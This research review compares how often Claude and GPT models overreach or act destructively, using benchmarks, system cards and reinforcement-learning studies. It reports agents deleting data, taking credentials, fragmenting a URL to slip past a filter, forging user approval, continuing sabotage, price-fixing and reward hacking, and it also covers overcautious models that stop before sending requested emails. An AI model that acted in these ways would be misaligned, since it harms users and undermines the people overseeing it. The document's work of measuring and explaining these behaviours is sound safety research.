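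Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two strongest performers in the study, recognized the danger after doing harm in 9.0% and 7.4% of their harmful runs, while no other model did so in more than 2.0%. In one task, a database script contained disguised commands that deleted two tables. Both GPT-5.4 and Ling-flash-2.0, a weaker model, ran it. GPT-5.4 then inspected the script, identified the loss and stopped, but Ling-flash-2.0 ran the script again and concluded that nobody had set the tables up yet. Recognizing the harm afterward is useful if the user has a backup, though reading the script before running it would have been better.

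Hu and colleagues suggest that these two models notice danger late more often because they attempt more tasks. Their figures don't support this, since both have higher incapability rates than most of the other models. Incapability includes unnecessary refusals, so a better explanation may be that they are generally more alert to risk, sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

### When caution looks like failure

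A test can also avoid rewarding inaction by scoring usefulness and safety together. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, did this for personal assistants that work across email, calendars, shops and files. They gave 17 models 134 tasks, 12 of which contain a safety risk inside an otherwise legitimate job. The score for each of these 12 tasks is

safety score = completion score − deductions for violations

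with a minimum of zero. An agent that does nothing scores zero, so it can't pass for a safe one.

Kimi-K2.7-Code, a Moonshot model, had the highest overall score of the 17 models (76.0 out of 100) but scored only 51.3 on the safety tasks. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 had slightly lower overall scores (74.7 and 72.9) and the two highest safety scores (59.5 and 58.6). Long and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't rise steadily with capability. They found that runs were often unsafe because the agent did too much. Capable agents gathered information from many places, combined it and changed files they didn't need to change.

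The ranking is fragile. With 12 tasks, one task can move a model's safety score by up to 8.3 points, slightly more than the gap between Kimi-K2.7-Code and GLM-5.1. Only two of the tasks mainly test careless deletion, and most of the others concern privacy and manipulation. The combined score also doesn't show why a model did badly. An agent that earns 0.9 for its work and loses 0.4 for deleting someone's notes gets the same 0.5 as one that does half the job and harms nothing.

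On the ordinary tasks, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes worked out the right action but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form, even though the user had asked for it. This caution lowered their completion scores, so Opus 4.8's rank of ninth among the 17 models probably understates its ability. The caution that prevents overreach can therefore lower a model's score on a capability benchmark, and a count of harmful runs can make an incompetent model look safe. If both happen, stronger models will appear to overreach more, compared with weaker ones, than they really do.

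However, when Long and colleagues measured agents' habits directly from their actions, models with higher scores were somewhat less likely to edit a file they hadn't read and more likely to check the result after a change. The correlations across 17 models are modest, at −0.37 and +0.35, but they fit the expectation that greater capability reduces accidental damage. They don't conflict with the unsafe runs, because an agent can read a file carefully, edit it correctly and check the result without permission to touch it.

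### Size and generation in one company's models

Comparing models from a single developer removes some of the differences in training. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, the larger GPT-5.6 models were no less destructive than the smaller ones, but the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions. OpenAI also looked for unauthorized transactions, excessive access and attempts to get around controls, and says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take such harmful actions.

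A comparison of four models is too small to show whether Astra's better results come from its greater ability. OpenAI also changed the data it trained Astra on and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, so Astra differs from the others in more than ability.

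## How training raises and lowers overreach

A developer who rewards a model only for the result can unintentionally teach it to overreach. The same kind of training can teach restraint if the developer also penalizes damage.

### How a reward can teach recklessness

In a common form of reasoning training, the model attempts each task many times. The training program reinforces what the model did in attempts that scored above the task's average and discourages what it did in the others.

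Suppose a model in training is asked to fix a bug, but a protected file is in the way. In some attempts the model stops and reports the problem, so the tests still fail and it gets no reward. In others it looks for a way around the protection, and a few of these attempts pass. Training therefore favors persistence, because only the attempts that kept going are rewarded. If a passing attempt also deleted an unrelated folder, training makes that deletion more likely too. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO, a widely used training method, gives equal credit to everything the model wrote in an attempt.

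Something similar happened during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. One task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool to delete them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions in other situations.

An invented example shows how large a penalty for side effects has to be. A model can do a task in two ways. The careful way passes the tests in 60% of attempts and does damage in 1%. The reckless way passes in 80% and does damage in 21%. The reward is 1 for passing, minus a penalty *c* whenever the attempt does damage, so the average rewards are

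careful = 0.60 − 0.01*c*

reckless = 0.80 − 0.21*c*

| Penalty *c* | Careful | Reckless | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Reckless |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.695 | Reckless |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | Careful |

The preference flips at a penalty of 1, when one damaging action costs as much as one passed task earns. In general,

penalty at which the preference flips = difference in pass rates ÷ difference in damage rates

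If the scoring program notices only half of the damage, the penalty has to be twice as large. It also has to be larger on tasks that are hard to do carefully. If careful work passes 10% of the time on such tasks and reckless work passes 50%, with the same damage rates as before, training favors careful work only when the penalty exceeds 2. A penalty of 1.5 would then discourage recklessness on the easier tasks but still encourage it on the harder ones.

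A more capable model may succeed more often by careful means, which lowers this threshold, or get better at making shortcuts work, which raises it.

Penalties also depend on a grader, and a model can learn to please the grader instead of taking more care. Anthropic studied this in a version of Claude Mythos 5, a model it released to selected partners in June 2026. Internal signs that the model was taking its grader into account became more common during training, mainly in the coding tasks where the grader was easiest to exploit. When the researchers suppressed these signs, the model declared less often that it was following the user's instructions, and its reward fell. It had apparently been earning some of its reward by talking about compliance. Anthropic saw no large effect of the suppression on more serious behavior.

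### Whether reasoning training itself is to blame

The suspicion that reasoning training raises overreach goes back to the first reasoning models. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) put 12 models in charge of simulated high-stakes decisions about wars and laboratories. In each round, the agent chose from a short list of actions, one of which was catastrophic. It could ask a supervisor for permission to take that action, but the supervisor always refused. Another model reported what happened next, and the researchers set it to deliver bad news about 75% of the time to keep the agent under pressure.

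Most of the models took the catastrophic action in some runs. Among ordinary models, those with better reasoning scores did so less often, but OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models did so unusually often. Models with better reasoning scores were more likely to go ahead after the supervisor had refused. Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning often increases the danger.

These models are now far out of date, and the comparison couldn't show that reasoning training was the cause, because the reasoning models also differed from the others in size, data and safety training. The short list of actions and the constant bad news also left the agents few harmless ways to succeed.

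A better test compares one model before and after training. Anthropic came closest to doing this for overreach with Mythos Preview. It collected transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the misbehavior, and had two versions of the model continue from there. The first was the pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and the second had been through all of Anthropic's later training. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased the most from the first version to the second, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common.

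In this comparison, overreach and damage moved in opposite directions, but the sizes of the changes are uncertain. The transcripts came from trained versions of the model, and Anthropic later noted that models act destructively more often when they continue their own transcripts, which would exaggerate a rise. But the transcripts may also have contained early hints of misbehavior that the pretrained model continued, which would hide a rise. The later training also included far more than reasoning training, so another part of it could have caused the rise in overeagerness.

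Anthropic searched the training data for phrases and commands typical of the aggressive behavior and found examples that had reinforced very similar behavior. At least some of the overreach therefore seems to be a specific habit that the model learned from being rewarded for it. Researchers had much less success explaining the changes by a more general shift inside the model.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly, although they studied harmful searches rather than overreach. They took Qwen and Llama models that already refused harmful requests and trained them to answer questions with a search tool, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But when a short prompt made them search before they could refuse, their searches were much more harmful than the original models',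 with safety scores up to about 69% lower.

Search safety fell as accuracy rose over 200 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the reward. Searches that closely match the question tend to find the answer, so training favored them. The original models had often turned a harmful request into a harmless search.

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward, much like *c* in the invented example. They had identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied harmful searches, and the penalty for each search grew as the activity came closer to that pattern. Within 200 steps, search safety returned to its original level, with no loss of accuracy and only 0.3% more computing. The penalty could remove the reckless strategy with so little sacrifice because the strategy had added little accuracy. On tasks where the shortcut is the only way to pass, a developer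 would have to accept a lower score.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model safer. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used it to improve the safety of a small reasoning model, which then gave fewer unsafe answers, especially about self-harm. The model answered in text and took no actions, so the result is weak evidence about agents. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning harms safety no matter what it rewards.

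### When cheating spreads to other conduct

Rewarding a model for one narrow kind of misconduct, such as gaming a test, may also make it misbehave in unrelated situations. This is called "emergent misalignment". Anthropic reported an example in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests could be gamed. The models learned to game the tests, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

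The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that gaming the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but this no longer leads it to misbehave in other ways. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for something it has permission to do isn't learning to break rules.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 103 programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests can't be passed honestly. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. The researchers then put them in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it worked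 for a trading firm and could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague.

The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these tests, and misbehavior rose at about the point in training when cheating took hold. Models with an inoculation prompt scored much like models that had never learned to cheat, as did models trained on a version of the puzzles with the loopholes closed.

This last comparison bears directly on whether reinforcement learning is at fault. Both groups started from the same model and went through the same kind of training, but misconduct spread only where cheating was rewarded. The experiment was small, with 24 training steps and five runs for each condition, and it measured blackmail and deceit, which are very different from deleting the wrong folder. It did not test whether rewarding shortcuts also makes an agent more careless with files, a ​concern similar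 to the one Anthropic raised about the emptied files.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by changing its beliefs. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated view of a behavior therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what it will learn from being rewarded for that behavior.

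Inoculation prompting also has problems. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. In a separate study, Anthropic reports that a good inoculation prompt can be hard to pick in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

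For overreach, the larger drawback of inoculation is that the model still learns the shortcut. Developers can address the habit itself by closing the loophole or penalizing its use, but only for loopholes they have found.

### What OpenAI changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

After training GPT-5.6 to work without extra cautious prompts, OpenAI attributed some of the model's overreach to its persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which are widely used inside the company. OpenAI also observed that the problem could be worse when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) emphasized persistence.

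In one case, a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a remote job running, but the job couldn't read its files in cloud storage. The model searched hidden folders on the local machine for saved credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had never authorized it to look for credentials or move them. A reward based only on whether the job was running would have counted this as a success.

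Persistence explains this case well, but it doesn't explain why the model was persistent. If GPT-5.6 Sol overreaches more than GPT-5.5 under the same effort settings and system prompts, the difference must come from how OpenAI built or trained the two models, and OpenAI does not describe what it rewarded during training.

OpenAI says a little more about how it trained GPT-6 Astra. It changed the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, and it used many varied examples to teach the model to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It also trained the model to use common sense in agent work. OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in training.

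OpenAI describes these changes in a few sentences and does not disclose how large the penalties are, how its graders recognize an unauthorized action, or how Astra would have behaved without any one of the changes. An outsider can't tell whether the penalties or the examples accounted for most of the effect. If the penalties did, other developers could copy them fairly easily, while changing the pretraining data would mean restarting training from the beginning.

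Three tests give better evidence that the training carried over to new situations. OpenAI built two of them, the restriction tests on warnings and on denials by an automated reviewer, after Astra had finished training. It says it created no training tasks to match the third, which has a planted hacking target. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three, so it must have learned something broader than the right answers to those tests.

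The workplace tests were run with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did in 3.4%. Adding the policy cut Sol's rate to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%. Astra seems to have already learned in training much of what Sol had to get from the policy.

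When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, even though many other kinds of misconduct had decreased. In one replay, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. One possible reason is that using a credential without authorization doesn't break anything, so a grader looking for damage would see little sign of it. A more skilled model may also be able to find credentials in more places.

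### Recognizing a transgression and committing it anyway

Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes represented a reckless action as off-limits while carrying it out, which suggests that recklessness does not come only from misunderstanding. The evidence came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language.

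In one test, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then broke the web address into fragments so that the filter wouldn't recognize it. The tool described this step as a deliberate way to get past the filter, but the model's own reasoning never mentioned that purpose.

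Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, and that its output shows which concepts the model associates with a situation but not that the model reasons about them. The examples also came from transcripts that other methods had already flagged as concerning, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Written reasoning from a different test supports the same conclusion. Andon Labs, an outside company, tested Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards. The model ran a simulated vending machine business in which only the most profitable agent would keep operating. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. Part of its justification was that no real people would be harmed, so it might behave better with real customers. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, which suggests that recognizing a wrong sometimes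 stopped it.

These cases suggest that better understanding alone will not stop models from being reckless. In the invented example, neither reward formula depends on whether the model can foresee the damage. If the penalty is below 1, even a model that predicts every side effect perfectly earns more by being reckless.

But a model can represent an action as a violation without judging it to be wrong. Anthropic describes a case in which a safety check stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then left a gap in the script where the user could add the setting. Internal signals linked to evasion and breaking policy were active as it wrote this, but other evidence suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate because the user would make the final choice. The check blocked this version too, and the model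 then wrote a clean script. A better understanding of the check's purpose could still have helped in a case like this.

Anthropic also tested whether such internal signals affect what the model does. In one session, Mythos Preview was searching the memory of a running program for credentials. When researchers strengthened a signal associated with unsafe code, the model mostly stopped and refused. When they weakened it, the model completed the task by ordinary means without considering the search. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more common, and only a strong one led to refusal. Apparently, recognizing that an action is dangerous can lead the model to consider it, even when the recognition is too weak to stop the model.

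In an early version of Mythos Preview, deliberating before acting made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it drew attention to the risks. Strengthening signals linked to a cautious or analytical character led the model to deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while strengthening signals for feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's suspicion about high reasoning effort, but a model can use extra thinking either to consider what might go wrong or to search for another way past an obstacle. Training affects which it does. If the reward ignores side effects, the model has little reason to think about risk.

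### The cost of asking too often

Developers can also make the penalty too large. In the invented example, an agent that does nothing earns zero. Because even a careful agent occasionally does damage, careful work earns more than zero only if the penalty is below 60. Above 60, the best strategy is never to act. On the harder tasks, where careful work passes 10% of the time, that limit falls to 10, and careful work earns more than reckless work only if the penalty is above 2. Harder tasks leave a narrower range of penalties that teach the model neither to be reckless nor to give up.

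A real agent usually has a third choice, which is to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of damage × cost of the damage > cost of the question

If answering a question takes the user two minutes and recovering from a wrong deletion would take ten hours, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 300. For an edit that takes four minutes to undo, it should ask only if the edit is more likely than not to be wrong. An agent that asks equally often in both situations is wasting the user's time in one or taking too much risk in the other. Better understanding helps here, since the agent has to estimate both how likely a mistake is and how long it would take to fix.

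Training can also distort a model's choice between asking and acting. If no simulated user can answer, an attempt that ends in a question fails the tests and earns no reward, even if the question was sensible. If the developer rewards every question, the model can avoid difficult work by asking for permission it already has. In one of its GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI treats it as misconduct to ask for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it. Anthropic likewise scores its models on whether they take the downsides of caution into account.

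Some current models stop too early, as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 did with emails that users had asked them to send. A fall in overreach is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many needless questions the agent asked.

Needless questions also make the necessary ones less effective, because people who have already approved many prompts rarely catch the dangerous one.

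## Rates across successive Claude and GPT releases

Anthropic and OpenAI both compare their new models with older ones on tests of destructive behavior. Tasks and graders usually differ less within one company than between companies, so these comparisons are the most direct record of how the rates changed as models became more capable. But both companies revise their tests often, and one version may cover only two or three models, so the results don't form a continuous series.

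### Anthropic's simulated production test

In early 2026, Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Mythos Preview for their own work, and some of the model's shortcuts did damage. In one case described in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the model's system card, someone asked the model to stop one evaluation and it stopped everyone's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic built two new tests to measure this kind of behavior.

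In one test, the agent is partway through a job on a simulated live production system and must finish it. The job is clear but hard to do without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. Another model generates the result of each command, so no real system can be damaged.

The agent fails if it takes a destructive or highly risky action. It also fails if it is "ineffective", which means it refuses before finding a real obstacle, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. Counting both keeps a model from scoring well by doing nothing.

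The final version of Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for a total failure rate of 0.8%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives the totals for two older models from Anthropic's chart: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The total failure rate fell by about two-thirds from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by about nine-tenths from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while capability rose.

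These totals include both destructive and ineffective runs, so they are not rates of destruction. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of each, at 0.3% destructive and 0.5% ineffective. Opus 4.6 had a total of 8.2% and exceeded both of those rates, so its destructive rate could be anywhere between 0.3% and 7.7%. Destructive actions may have become anywhere from slightly rarer to about 25 times rarer from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

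An early version of Mythos Preview also did worse than the final one on both counts. The most serious incidents at Anthropic involved early versions that predated the most effective changes to the model's training. The early and final versions were probably close in capability, so at least some of the improvement probably came from training aimed at the problem.

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported on destructive actions using a replay test instead of the production test. The production test may no longer have been very informative, since an earlier model's total of 0.8% left little room for improvement.

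### Replaying Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's other test uses real sessions, because simulated emergencies may not resemble real work. To evaluate Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its internal Claude Code sessions for moments when a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut off each transcript just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose what to do next. Another model judged whether each choice was destructive.

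*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18–25% of the time and Opus 4.6 40–48%. The rates are this high because every transcript stops at a point where a model actually did damage. Even at those points, both models chose something else more than half the time, which Anthropic takes as a sign that such actions are abnormal.

The choice of transcripts can bias this comparison. Suppose two models each do damage at 10% of decision points, but never at the same ones. A test that uses only the points where the first model did damage will make that model look much worse, even though both do damage equally often. Anthropic therefore used transcripts from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but its lead differed greatly between them. Its lead on its own transcripts is more convincing because the bias should have worked against it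 there, though some of those transcripts came from earlier versions.

By June, Anthropic had redesigned the test. Each model could now continue for up to eight actions, because in trials fewer than 2% of runs had their first destructive command after the eighth action. When the model read a file that the original session had read, it got the real contents. For other commands, Claude Opus 4.7 made up a result based on a long description of the environment, which kept the details consistent. Opus 4.7 also rated each run from 0 to 10 on several scales. It saw only the model's commands, not its reasoning or commentary, so the model's justifications couldn't improve the score.

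Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, but its destructive actions had wider effects, for example on a shared database rather than local code. Both models were more destructive than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out between them. Mythos 5 also bypassed safeguards and went beyond the request more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the result an apparent regression, although it flagged only 1–2% of Claude Code sessions as destructive.

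### The wider audit

Anthropic also runs a much broader audit, in which one model plays the user in thousands of scenarios and a judge scores the tested model's behavior. One score, "reckless tool use", covers consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. The judge gives every score in every scenario, including many where the behavior is very unlikely to come up, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

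Mythos Preview was less reckless in this audit than earlier models, and Anthropic found no case in which the final version failed to tell the user about a highly destructive action. But incidents at Anthropic became more frequent with this model, which Anthropic attributes partly to people using it for more things and, to a lesser extent, to worse behavior in its early versions.

Mythos 5 was slightly more reckless in the audit than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but much less reckless than Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, it had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. Across all of Anthropic's behavioral tests, the company judged Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and about as aligned as Opus 4.8.

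The UK AI Security Institute found a sharper rise on a different measure. It gave each model a transcript in which the model seemed to have already started sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Sabotage is more serious misconduct than a careless deletion, and such a transcript may never occur in real use. But like the replay test, this test measures whether a model continues harmful behavior that has already started.

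Results can also depend heavily on the version of the test. When outside testers ran a similar experiment in April, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version of it did so in 7%, compared with 2% in June. The June testers used new methods to make the situations more realistic, and they tested the released model instead of unfinished versions. Comparing April's 7% with June's 14% would suggest that the rate doubled, but it was seven times as high when both figures came from the June test.

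### Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than the public version of Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most capable model when it came out. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has no separate test of destructive actions, but several other measures are relevant to them.

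Anthropic had enlarged its audit from about 2,900 sessions per model to about 4,100, and it also ran older models through the new version. Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Mythos 5 was the most willing to skip a step that needed human approval, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also tried to reach resources outside its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, and it ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did. Anthropic describes its overall level of uncooperative behavior, which includes reckless tool use, as similar to that of other recent models. The audit therefore doesn't clearly show that the regression in June had gone away.

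Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. It found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model), which it thinks is probably a lower rate than Mythos 5's. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free up computing power, and it got past this requirement by quoting approval that the user had never written.

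The rate of 0.01% is not directly comparable with the 1–2% of sessions that Anthropic flagged in June, because it is measured per completion. If each session has 200 completions and one session in 100 contains a single bad completion, the rate is 1% of sessions but 0.005% of completions. The two figures also count different behavior, so they are not evidence that destructive actions became 100 times rarer over the summer.

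A simulated hacking test gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic built it in September, after several Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. In the worst of those cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In the simulated version, models could solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%.

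All three models faced the same exercise, so the drop is not just the result of a different test. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier for this behavior, and the models before it might have had rates of 30% or lower. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

### Misconduct during training

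On one large family of coding tasks in Anthropic's reinforcement learning records, every model Anthropic tested from Opus 4.6 through Fable 5 obtained answers it wasn't supposed to have, and was rewarded for it, in 0.12–0.44% of attempts. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was about 0.06%. Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shares with the most recent older models, Anthropic flagged such efforts in roughly 20–28% of attempts, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end.

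False reports became rarer too. On shared tasks, Opus 4.6's final report contradicted its actions 0.59% of the time, compared with 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Most of this drop came before Mythos 5.1. The rate was 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.16–0.30% for the later models that preceded Mythos 5.1.

The measured rate at which models misuse passwords and other credentials depends heavily on which tasks Anthropic counts. On tasks that were already in use for the oldest of these models, Anthropic flagged misuse in fewer than 0.01% of each model's attempts, and in none of Mythos 5.1's. Across all the tasks Mythos 5.1 trained on, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. The newer tasks probably give a model more reason to look for credentials, or more places to find them.

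Claude models showed no progress on one test, in which Anthropic gave them computer tasks that began at a login screen without telling them the password. Every model tested tried to get in without permission in every run, usually by guessing the password. Mythos 5.1 went on to more extreme measures in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behavior partly to training tasks that accidentally rewarded it.

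Published comparisons of the later models mostly measure honesty. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight measures of misleading users, including claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. Claude Opus 5.5, which scores slightly higher on Anthropic's capability index, did better still on most of them. Peralice's tests of Fable 5.2 in November measured cheating on tasks, so they don't add data on destructive actions either.

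### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI estimates how a new model will behave by giving it requests that people made to an older one, a method it calls deployment simulation. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data, removed the last answer from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It then automatically labeled the new answers for content that breaks its rules and used the results to forecast rates in real use, such as about 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 responses.

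OpenAI checks the forecasts by also replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. In a perfect simulation, the rate of problems in the replays would match the rate in the original conversations. The two rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare problems. OpenAI compares two models using simulated rates for both, so that an error affecting both equally cancels out.

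OpenAI tests new models for destructive behavior on coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor looks for misbehavior in the model's actions, and OpenAI grades each problem by severity. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra has shown misbehavior above severity level 3, which includes deleting cloud data without approval.

GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in these replays than GPT-5.4, mostly at low severity. The next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, took serious (level 3) actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The rate then fell with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the monitor flagged 73 level 3 actions by Sol and 34 by Astra on the same 54,218 tasks, or about one per 740 tasks for Sol and one per 1,600 for Astra.

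With counts this small, it is worth checking whether chance could explain the difference. If the flags are independent of each other, then

ratio of rates = 34 ÷ 73 = 0.47, with a 95% range of about 0.31 to 0.70

Astra's true rate is therefore probably 30–69% lower than Sol's. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, so not every kind of misconduct declined.

Astra took level 3 actions about half as often as Sol, but whether that is below GPT-5.5's rate depends on how much the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Astra's rate would be about 30% below GPT-5.5's if Sol's was 1.5 times GPT-5.5's, and about 40% above it if Sol's was three times GPT-5.5's.

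Linking the comparisons into one series is also risky. OpenAI changed its ChatGPT simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use. If the coding simulation changed in a similar way, GPT-5.5 was measured differently when it did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 than when it did better than Sol.

### The results by release

Each result in the table can be compared only with results on the same measure for the models listed in the last column. The other rows come from different tests or different versions of a test.

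| Release | Measure | Result | Compare only with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated production test, all failures | 25.0% | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated production test, all failures | 8.2% | Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April replay test, next action destructive | 40–48% | Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated production test, all failures | 0.8% (0.3% destructive) | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 |
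| Claude Mythos Preview | April replay test, next action destructive | 18–25% | Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June replay test, up to eight actions | More destructive than Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June replay test, up to eight actions | Least destructive of the three | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June replay test, up to eight actions | About as likely as Mythos Preview, with wider impact | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 |
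| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise, severely harmful action | About 80% | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hacking exercise, severely harmful action | About 30% | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Hacking exercise, severely harmful action | About 30% | Mythos 5, Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Replay of internal coding tasks, all severities | Slightly worse than GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replay of internal coding tasks, level 3 | More often than GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
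| GPT-5.6 Sol | Level 3 flags on 54,218 matched tasks | 73 (0.13%) | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | Level 3 flags on 54,218 matched tasks | 34 (0.06%) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The percentages can't be used to rank the two companies. Sol's 0.13% is a share of all the tasks OpenAI replayed, while Mythos Preview's 18–25% is a share of moments Anthropic picked because a model had done damage there.

### Where the rates rose and whether the rises lasted

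Destructive behavior rose in both Claude and GPT models in mid-2026, then fell in a later model from each company. The evidence for the fall is stronger for GPT, because OpenAI found both the rise and the fall by replaying ordinary coding work. OpenAI's data-overwrite scores also got worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, after improving over most of the earlier releases.

Anthropic found a rise in destructive actions in replays of ordinary coding sessions, but the clearest fall came in a hacking exercise. A model can stop attacking outside systems and still be careless with a shared database. The audit and the internal monitoring suggest that Mythos 5.1 respects restrictions better than Mythos 5 did, but neither shows that its destructive actions became rarer or less damaging. Running Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through the June replay test would answer this directly.

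Sorting the Claude models by capability instead of release date does not produce a steady trend either. According to Anthropic (2026), Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier Claude model, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier set by Mythos Preview. In the replays, Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 and more destructive than Opus 4.8, although it was more capable than both. The two comparisons used different versions of the test, but both differences were clear, and capability alone can't explain them both.

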